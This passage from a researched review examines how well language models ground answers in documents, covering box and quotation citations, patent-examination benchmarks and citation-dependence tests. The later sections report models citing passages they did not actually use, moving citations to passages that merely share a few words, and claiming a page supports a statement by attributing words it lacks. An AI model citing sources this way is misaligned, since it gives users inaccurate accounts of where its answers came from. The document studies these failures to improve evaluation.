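The model also has to draw boxes more precisely around small elements for them to match. If a table is 200 units high and the model draws a box of the right size 70 units too low (about two centimetres on an A4 page), the box and the table share 130 units of height and together cover 270. The overlap is 0.48, so the box fails. For a one-line paragraph 20 units high, a box fails if it is two millimetres too low.

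The judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, which was also one of the tested models. On 200 samples, its average grades were within 0.16 points of human experts' averages. Similar averages don't show that the judge and the experts agreed on individual answers, which matters because an answer graded 3 fails and one graded 4 can pass.

### Results for twenty models

The table shows half of the models, and all scores are out of 100. Page recall is the share of the pages containing crucial evidence that the model cited. All of these models are older than the leading ones of December 2026.

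| Model | Answer score | SAA | Relevance | Recall | Page recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 83.6 | 66.0 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 67.5 | 31.0 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 | 59.8 | 27.4 | 90.3 |
| Seed2.0-Pro | 81.3 | 44.1 | 54.9 | 28.5 | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 33.7 | 56.6 | 18.2 | 69.3 |
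| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 35.3 | 11.3 | 57.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69.8 | 20.2 | 35.0 | 11.6 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 25.0 | 7.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 7.5 | 14.7 | 1.0 | 31.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3.6-Plus answered about equally well, but their SAA scores differ by 58.5 points, a gap that a buyer comparing only answers would miss.

The answer score is an average grade multiplied by 20, not the share of right answers, so subtracting SAA from it does not show how many right answers had bad evidence. A model whose answers all earned a 3 would have an answer score of 60 but no right answers by SAA's standard.

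If grades are whole numbers, a model's average grade limits the share of its right answers that could have lacked adequate evidence. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.36. Wrong answers earn at most 3 and right ones at most 5, so at least 68% of its answers were right. Since 59% passed the joint test, between 13% and 41% of its right answers lacked adequate evidence. The same calculation gives 73% to 83% for Qwen3.6-Plus and at most 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

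Questions with a single PDF come closest to the task of finding a passage in a known document. GPT-5.4's SAA was 61.7 on these questions and 55.1 when the evidence was spread over several documents. Layout mattered more, with the best SAA at 85.0 on academic and technical documents but 63.3 on newspapers, magazines and similar publications.

### Wrong evidence or wrong coordinates?

Ma and colleagues conclude that models often ground a correct answer in the wrong place, which they call attribution hallucination. Alternatively, some models may find the right place but be unable to express it as coordinates.

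To support their interpretation, Ma and colleagues sorted every answer with an SAA of 0 by cause. Depending on the model, 35% to 52% of these failures were correct answers that cited the wrong page or element. Only 1% to 5% were correct answers with a merely imprecise box.

This breakdown can't settle the question. If a model identifies the right table but gets its coordinates badly wrong, the box lands on something else and counts as a wrong element. For example, the text of GPT-5.4's contract answer correctly names the "Contract Optional Years" table in Appendix A, but its box encloses a different table. The "wrong page" group also includes answers with no box.

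The relevance score doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because the judge grades what is inside the box. It does show that recall alone understates GPT-5.4's performance, since the model's boxes often contained useful evidence even when they did not match a crucial element.

Page recall is more informative. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited 90.3% of the right pages but matched only 27.4% of the crucial elements, so most of its errors occurred within the right page. Qwen3.6-Plus cited only half of the right pages, which could mean it searched the wrong pages or often gave no box.

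Image resolution explains some of the gap between models. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels per page for Qwen3-VL-235B, its SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8, while its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. Most open models had received reduced images to begin with. But Qwen3.6-Plus received the same full-resolution images as GPT-5.4, so resolution can't explain its low score.

### Quotations instead of coordinates

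Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tested the rival explanation directly. They took 719 single-document questions from CiteVQA and gave six open models the same pages twice. The first time, the models had to give coordinates. The second time, they had to quote their evidence, and software located each quotation:

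1. A layout program divided every page into regions, such as paragraphs and tables.
2. An embedding model compared each quotation with images of the regions.
3. A program assigned each quotation to a similar region, with no region used twice.

When models cited sources by coordinates, 82% to 97% of their correct answers lacked adequate evidence, compared with 39% to 65% when they quoted them. Answer scores differed by at most 2.3 points between the two methods for five of the six models, so their comprehension of the documents was about the same with either method.

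The software could have found the evidence without the model's help, so Liu and colleagues also ran the search with the question alone, and with the question plus the model's answer. In another control, they replaced each box with the region it overlapped most on the page the model had named. The table gives recall in percent:

| Model | Boxes | Boxes moved to a region | Search: question only | Search: question and answer | Quotations |
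|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 9.8 | 27.1 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 1.3 | 5.0 | 27.6 | 37.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.9 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 32.5 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 | 6.5 | 29.1 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 42.8 | 44.5 |

For four of the models, quotations beat a search with the question alone by 7 to 19 points. These models had evidently found supporting text but could not give its coordinates. For Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3.5-9B, the advantage was under three points, so the search software may account for nearly all of their improvement.

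The good results with the question and answer are less convincing evidence that the models can locate the support for their answers, although Liu and colleagues treat them as further evidence of this. An answer that contains "$170" helps a search find the right table even if the model cannot locate the table itself.

Both explanations are therefore partly right for these open models. Asking for coordinates hides much of what the models can do, but many right answers still lacked good evidence when the models could quote. The software caused some of the remaining failures, because no region matched the labelled element for about 12% of the crucial evidence. Liu and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4 or Gemini with quotations, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's high recall shows that a model can learn to use coordinates.

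Quotations also have weaknesses. The instructions asked for verbatim text, but only 15% to 40% of quotations, depending on the model, exactly matched the text of a region. The software also assigns a region to every quotation, even an invented one. A chart without a caption has nothing to quote. For figures, Qwen3.5-27B's recall was 12.7% with quotations and 11.3% with boxes.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B to quote better evidence, which raised its recall from 39.9% to 51.3%. But the trained model cited 4.6 regions per answer instead of 2.1. When the researchers cut its citations back to the original number, recall fell to about 31%, so the gain came from citing more regions.

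### Naming the document and quoting the snippet

The same gap between a rough location and an exact one appears in plain text. In June 2026, Yeginbergen and colleagues tested FullCite, a method in which the model follows every statement in its answer with a document's identifier and a short verbatim quotation, or snippet. They compared three ways of producing these citations:

- **Prompting:** the instructions describe the format, and nothing enforces it.
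- **Constrained writing:** software blocks any next word that would break the format or depart from the document's text inside a quotation.
- **Repair:** the model writes freely, and software replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar text from the document the model named.

In the baseline, Gemma-3-12B answered without citations, and the documents were then searched for evidence. The questions came from the datasets ASQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ExpertQA (32 fields). The table gives F1 for documents and for snippets.

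| Method and model | ASQA, document | ASQA, snippet | BioASQ, document | BioASQ, snippet | ExpertQA, document | ExpertQA, snippet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, Qwen3-8B | 33.9 | 12.8 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 56.4 | 5.6 |
| Prompting, Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 | 12.4 | 36.6 | 28.8 | 42.2 | 16.0 |
| Constrained, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 17.4 | 65.8 | 27.2 |
| Constrained, Gemma-3-12B | 39.4 | 30.0 | 38.9 | 20.8 | 56.1 | 27.3 |
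| Repair, Qwen3-8B | 81.0 | 61.9 | 49.3 | 24.2 | 53.9 | 28.4 |
| Repair, Gemma-3-12B | 53.2 | 41.8 | 43.4 | 20.9 | 44.2 | 30.1 |
| Search afterwards | 93.7 | 75.1 | 47.4 | 16.8 | 82.5 | 32.7 |

Document F1 is higher than snippet F1 in every row. Copying errors explain only part of the difference, because snippet F1 stayed between 17 and 27 on BioASQ and ExpertQA even with constrained writing, which guarantees an exact quotation. The models must often have quoted real text that was not the gold snippet. Some of that text may still support the statement, because the labels are probably incomplete.

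ASQA is a poor test of whether a model can choose a document, because it supplies an average of 1.61 documents per question, so at least 39% of the questions come with only one. Qwen's document F1 of 33.9 with prompting is probably due more to missing citations than to wrong ones.

The large improvements on ASQA may also be overstated. When the output broke the format, the software had the model retry up to three times and then returned a refusal. It refused 42% of ASQA questions with repair and 57% with constrained writing. If the 42% covers both models, the F1 scores must leave out many of the refusals, because the models' average document F1 of 67 would otherwise be impossible. Part of the gain would then come from leaving out hard questions.

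Two problems lowered the scores. On BioASQ, which supplies five documents per question, 82% of the prompted citations pointed to the first two. Testers can check for this position bias by shuffling the documents. The prompted models also tended to answer yes-or-no questions without a citation. Both models are small, so larger ones may do better.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

A model that cites while it writes needs only one pass, but the result depends on how well it follows the citation format, as *C²-Cite* (2026) points out. Tracing the sources afterwards adds a second stage of processing, but it works with models not trained to cite.

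Neither citing sources while answering nor searching for them afterwards is clearly better. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on four datasets in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* and found a trade-off between coverage and citation correctness. The quality of the search mattered most with both approaches. In the FullCite comparison, searching afterwards gave the best snippets on ASQA and slightly better ones than FullCite on ExpertQA, but it did worse than most of the FullCite versions on BioASQ.

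Training can change which order works better. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, September 2026) tested three ways for models to mark evidence on images of single pages. The table gives F1 for the boxes, averaged here over the seven datasets in the test.

| Model | While answering | From the question alone | Given the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 40.4 | 44.2 | 46.8 |
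| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.9 | 21.1 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the task | 65.6 | 53.6 | 52.2 |

The two untrained models marked evidence worse when they also had to answer the question. Giving them the right answer helped, but they improved even without it when they only had to mark evidence, so doing both tasks at once was part of the difficulty. After training on examples from the same collection, the smaller model performed best when it did both tasks together, but another of the three trained models still performed best when given the answer.

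These scores also show that page numbers are only part of the problem. Each question comes with a single page, yet Qwen3-VL-32B, the best model without special training, had an F1 below 50 in all three conditions.

The two approaches can also complement each other. Liu and colleagues compared the model's quotations with the results of a search using the question and answer, and took the better result for each question. Recall was 52%, compared with 41% for the search alone. A real system would have to predict which result was better, so 52% is the most it could reach by choosing between them. Showing users both sets of passages would avoid this choice but give them more to read.

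Searching for a source after answering risks finding good support for something the model remembered or guessed, because the search looks for text that agrees with the answer.

### Quotations and page numbers in products

Anthropic's programming interface for Claude has the model cite sources as it writes, without requiring it to generate page numbers or character positions. According to Anthropic, the software first splits the user's documents into sentences, which the model can then cite. For a PDF, the response gives a range of page numbers. For plain text, it gives the exact quotation and the positions of its first and last characters.

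This design prevents some of the errors in the tests above. The interface never cites text outside the supplied documents, and Anthropic reports better recall and precision in its own tests than when it asked for citations in the prompt. But a citation to a real sentence can still fail to support the statement, and the interface does not guarantee a citation for every extracted value. Tests of such a product should count statements without a citation separately from statements with a wrong one.

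Through this interface, Claude still cannot cite images in PDFs or scanned documents without extractable text. In CiteVQA, images make up 7% of the crucial evidence and tables another 22%. If the contract with the hourly rates were a scan without a text layer, Claude could not cite its rate table.

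## What a score says about grounding

Suppose a model picks paragraph 58 of the email patent as the one that discloses "mapping the result to labels", and the examiner also cited paragraph 58. To conclude from this that the model is grounded in the patent, a tester has to assume four things:

- Paragraph 58 supports the statement.
- The paragraphs that the model passed over do not.
- The model chose paragraph 58 by comparing its text with the statement.
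- When the model goes on to answer a question or reach a verdict, it uses the content of paragraph 58.

A multiple-choice score does not show whether a model's writing depends on the supporting paragraph, because the model returns only a number.

### Is the answer key right?

Examiners usually have a good reason for citing a paragraph in a formal rejection, and random errors in the answer key lower scores more than they raise them. GPT-4o picked the gold paragraph, the one the examiner cited, in 56% of PANORAMA's questions. If 5% of the gold paragraphs did not support the claim, GPT-4o would still have picked a supporting paragraph in at least 51% of the questions. Systematic errors are more worrying, because a model trained on examiners' citations can learn to repeat them. For example, if examiners like to cite general overviews that disclose little, the model can learn to pick those too.

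A bigger problem is that an option marked wrong may also support the claim, because examiners leave many supporting passages uncited. If two of the five options supported the claim in 30% of the questions, a model that understood every paragraph and guessed between those two would score 85%. Any higher score would be evidence of something other than understanding, such as knowledge of examiners' habits. Nobody has measured how often questions in PANORAMA have two supporting options.

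Lim and colleagues ask for the paragraph that "best supports" the rejection. That criterion rules out a second paragraph that discloses less of the claim, but it doesn't decide between two that describe the same step.

### Did the model compare the texts?

The best evidence that models compare texts comes from FiNE-Patents, which required them to match passages to individual features. Qwen3.5-397B scored an F1 of 20.9 by feature, compared with 5.7 for a baseline that counted shared words. A general preference for the kind of paragraph that examiners cite would not have helped it much, because the model also had to assign each paragraph to the right feature. Knappich and colleagues also had not trained it on examiners' citations. The small models that overtook GPT-4o on PANORAMA did have such training, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

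A tester can check this by swapping the texts of paragraphs 44 and 58 everywhere in the prompt and leaving the numbers in place. A model that compares contents will now answer 44. A harder version changes the meaning of paragraph 58 but keeps most of its words, for example "The email goes to the folder that the user picks, whatever the network's output". A model that still chooses paragraph 58 is probably matching vocabulary. The tester has to allow "none" as an answer in this version, since the patent may no longer disclose the mapping.

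### Finding a passage and judging with it

If a model uses the passages it finds, supplying the right ones should help it reach the right conclusion. A separate task in PANORAMA supplies them. For each of 2,884 patent claims, Lim and colleagues gave the model the application's title, abstract and claims, the same parts of each cited patent, and the paragraphs that the examiner had relied on. The model then decided whether the claim should be allowed, rejected for lack of novelty, or rejected as obvious.

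The main score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts. For each model, the table gives the better of its two results (with and without written reasoning) and its score for choosing among five paragraphs.

| Model | Choosing the paragraph | Verdict with the cited paragraphs supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.33 | 34.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.96 | 31.79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.55 | 45.40 |
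| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.55 | 33.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on each task | 69.95 | 49.39 |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, fine-tuned on each task | 65.84 | 51.71 |
| Random answers | 27.10 | 32.33 |

GPT-4o was the best untrained model at choosing paragraphs, but its verdicts were little better than chance. When it answered directly, it recognised 74% of the obviousness rejections and 9% of the allowed claims. When it reasoned first, the figures were 24% and 72%. The change can't be due to the evidence, which was the same both times.

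Claude's macro F1 of 45.40 was the best without fine-tuning, and its accuracy was 48.27%. The published accuracies imply that examiners had rejected about half of the test claims as obvious. A model that always answered "obvious" would therefore have been right about 50% of the time, slightly more often than Claude, but its macro F1 would have been only 22.

Knappich and colleagues trained a claim-only classifier on this task. It reached a macro F1 of 41, higher than every language model that had not been fine-tuned, except Claude. The fine-tuned language models scored seven to eleven points higher than the classifier. They may have gained those points by using the cited paragraphs or by picking up more clues from the wording of the claims.

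The verdict labels are noisy. About 7% of the claims that experts checked were labeled with the wrong legal ground, and all three experts agreed on the ground for only 75%. A model that correctly finds a claim unpatentable but names the wrong ground gets no credit. Allowed claims had no cited paragraphs, so the researchers inserted one that the examiner had cited against another claim. The prompt misleadingly described it as potentially relevant to rejecting the allowed claim.

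Even so, this many labeling errors can't explain scores so close to chance. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, a perfect judge would still agree with about three-quarters of them.

#### The examiner's passages made no difference

FiNE-Patents offers a cleaner comparison because one model, Qwen3-30B, judged the same patent claims with passages it found itself and with those the examiner cited. It was right about novelty 61.5% of the time with its own passages and 61.6% with the examiner's, even though its own included less than half of the examiner's. On the small adversarial set, its accuracy was 61.7% with its own passages and 58.3% with the examiner's, a difference that may be due to chance.

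The published figures also imply that the model called about 57% of the rejected claims novel when given the examiner's passages. Knappich and colleagues conclude that finding passages is not the main limit on the accuracy of its verdicts.

A model can find a passage just by recognising which paragraph is closest to the feature, but to judge novelty it also has to decide whether that paragraph is close enough. Suppose paragraph 44 described a neural network that processes whole emails instead of word fragments. A search for "applying a neural network to the tokens" should probably still return it, but the feature would be missing, so the claim might be novel.

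A model can find better passages and still give less accurate verdicts. When Qwen3.5-397B read the patent once for each feature instead of once for all of them, it found slightly better passages, but its verdict accuracy fell from 69.1% to 63.3%. With the same change, Qwen3-30B's verdict accuracy fell from 61.4% to 57.9%.

One reason for caution is that Knappich and colleagues gave the examiner's passages to only one small model. They also report that examiners attached passages to an average of 4.5 of a claim's 6.2 features, so a careful reader limited to those passages might find some features missing and reasonably call the claim novel.

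Label noise is a third possible reason for low scores. The "not novel" label reflects an examiner's first opinion, which may be wrong, and nobody has measured how often two examiners would agree. The claim-only BERT classifier's 75% doesn't show that the labels are reliable, because wording can reveal whether a claim is the original or the granted version even if the examiner misjudged it. Qwen3.5-397B's 69.1% is better evidence. It is clearly higher than a smaller model's score on the same labels, so noise can't be the only thing that held the smaller model back.

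#### Other experiments with supplied evidence

In an earlier experiment, GPT-4o seemed to judge patent novelty less accurately when given extra evidence. Ikoma and Mitamura (2025), in *Can AI Examine Novelty of Patents?*, asked it to judge novelty from US patent claims alone and then from the claims plus the paragraphs the examiner had cited. Its best accuracy was 72.9% without the paragraphs and 58.0% with them.

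The first figure is probably inflated. Granted claims in the training data averaged 216 words and rejected ones 112. Ikoma and Mitamura balanced the lengths for training and validation, but apparently not for the main test. GPT-4o may have used length as a clue, and relied on it less when given paragraphs to read.

The 58.0% score is still informative because it is only slightly better than guessing. One of the researchers also tried 20 length-balanced examples and got 13 right from the claim alone and 12 with the paragraphs. Twenty examples are far too few to establish a human baseline, but the result suggests that people may also struggle to recover these labels from the text supplied.

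*PatRe* gives models whole documents instead of paragraphs. Models wrote office actions either with no prior art or with the references from the real examination, and the table shows how often they reached the same decision as the examiner.

| Model | No prior art | References supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.6% | 49.7% |
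| GPT-4o-mini | 24.4% | 43.3% |

Only GPT-4o-mini improved much, and it started far below the others. About 45% of the office actions in the dataset are allowances, so a program that always allowed the application would have done nearly as well as the best of these models.

Giving a model the right text does help when the text contains the answer. In CiteVQA, Ma and colleagues gave four open models only the pages that contained the evidence, and the models' answer scores rose by 2.0 to 5.3 points. When the models received the one relevant document instead of several, scores rose by 5.0 to 13.4 points. Part of the gain may come from the shorter input, but finding the evidence was evidently an obstacle in this test. A patent verdict is different because it requires a further judgment that the passage doesn't contain.

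### Correct citations and citations the answer depended on

A model can cite a correct passage without having used it, as when it already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany.

Whether a model reads the document or answers from memory matters when the document describes something unusual. Most classifiers, including the one in the email patent, choose the category with the highest output. If another patent sent each email to the folder with the second-highest output, a model answering from memory would get it wrong. A test made up of ordinary documents would not detect this problem.

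Wallat and colleagues point out that when a system answers first and looks for sources in a separate step, its citations cannot reflect how it produced the answer. They can still be correct. When a model writes the answer and citations together, the citations may reflect what it used, but a tester has to run an experiment to find out.

### Changing the source and asking again

The most direct experiment changes a fact in the source. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes a procedure that needs no human judge:

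1. Find a value that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages.
2. Replace it with a false value everywhere in the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the question again.
4. If the new answer contains the false value, the model used the passages. If it contains the original value, the model relied on memory. If it contains both or neither, discard the case.

The procedure leaves out questions that already contain the value, since the tester cannot edit the question.

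If changing a fact in the text changes the model's answer, that is strong evidence that the model used the text. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that it didn't, because a model that reads "the capital of Germany is Munich" may correct the error and answer "Berlin". Replacing a value with another plausible one, such as a different hourly rate in a contract, avoids this problem because the model can't tell that the new value is wrong.

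Replacing the value everywhere also prevents the test from showing which passage the model used. To test only paragraph 58, the tester would have to edit it alone, but if the abstract repeats the fact, the model can still take the original value from there. Removing a passage, as *ProvenAI* does with whole documents, has the same problem. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in their definition, under which a model may respond to an altered source by turning to other evidence.

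#### Moving a citation with a few words

In a different experiment, Wallat and colleagues (2024) had Command R+, a model designed to cite documents, answer questions using Wikipedia. They then copied a short phrase from each answer into another document, left the supporting passage unchanged, and asked again. Command R+ cited the altered document for that phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had selected it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

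These rates cover only the 63% to 70% of reruns in which the model repeated the phrase. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so it may sometimes have cited the altered document as well as the original.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, which had to give exactly one citation per sentence. They copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage that the model had received but not cited. The table shows how often the model then cited that passage for the sentence.

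| Question set | Source of passages | Citations that moved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

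Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model cited these passages without the added words. It never did, because removing the words restores the original prompt, and the model then repeats its original answer. This control matters more when the original answer already cites the altered passage for another sentence. In that case, 100% of answers cited the passage somewhere without the change and 79% to 90% did with it, so the added words did not make citing it more common.

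They then tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably less likely to move its citations, and one was slightly more likely to do so on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points, so this kind of training had at most a modest effect on how the agents cited.

These results are good evidence that a small model sometimes chooses its citation by matching words. They are weaker evidence that it answered from memory, because it may have taken the answer from the article about Ledger and then attached the wrong citation. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage does contain the added words, so citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies.

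Comparing a model's answers before and after an edit provides evidence that they depend on what was edited. Looking inside the model can also help explain how it selects a citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* identifies components in Llama 3.1 8B that together produce citations, and intervenes on them to restore missing citations. Users of commercial models can't do this because they don't have access to the model's internals.

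### What else a wrong answer can mean

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model is ungrounded, since it can have several other causes:

| Cause | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The key is missing a supporting passage | The model returns paragraph 77, which describes the same step as 58 | Have a qualified reader judge both without knowing which is gold |
| The output is unusable | The model explains its choice but gives no number | Count invalid answers separately and read a sample |
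| The support is spread over several paragraphs | The claim needs 31, 44 and 58, but the key lists only 44 | Ask about one feature at a time |
| The prompt did not ask for checking | Asked for the "most relevant" paragraph, the model returns one on the same subject | Define support in the prompt and rerun the failures |
| The model missed the passage | It overlooks 58 among 100 paragraphs | Rerun with 58 and a few distractors |
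| The model misjudged the passage | It denies that 58 discloses the mapping | Show it 58 alone and ask |

It makes sense to count invalid answers first, because a program can do it. For the remaining failures, the tester can show the model the gold passage and a few distractors, one at a time, and ask whether each supports the statement. If the model accepts only the gold passage, it can judge the text and probably failed to find the passage in the document. Accepting the gold passage is not evidence of this if the model accepts all the distractors too.

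If the model rejects the gold passage, a person has to check the passage, because either the model or the answer key may be wrong. The tester can also show the model all the paragraphs that the examiner cited against the claim. If the model rejects paragraph 44 alone, for example, but accepts paragraphs 31, 44 and 58 together, it has probably interpreted the text correctly, and the test should not have relied on a single paragraph.

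A new prompt needs testing on correct answers as well as failures. Verma's stricter instructions led models to catch more wrong pages but also to reject more sound citations. A tester who reran only the failures would have seen the improvement but missed the additional rejections.

### A passage that a person can check

For many users, it doesn't matter how the model chose a passage. If paragraph 58 supports the statement, an examiner can cite it whether the model understood the patent, matched a few words or guessed. Knappich and colleagues similarly argue that naming passages lets patent professionals inspect the source behind each step of the model's analysis.

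A model can save a reader most of the reading time even if it returns several wrong paragraphs for each right one. The earlier patents in FiNE-Patents average about 11,700 words, which takes roughly 50 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A typical paragraph of about 100 words takes less than half a minute.

This works only if the user reads the passage itself. A model's explanation isn't enough, because models sometimes accept a page as support by attributing to it words it doesn't contain. The user may also need to read the surrounding paragraphs, because a later one may limit what the cited one describes.

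An answer of "none" is much harder to check. If the model reports that the email patent never mentions mapping to labels, the examiner has no passage to read and would have to search all 100 paragraphs. The examiner would also have to search the document to find any gold passages that the model left out of its list. In both cases the user has to rely on the model's measured recall, and on a separate test of how often it answers "none" when the document lacks the feature.
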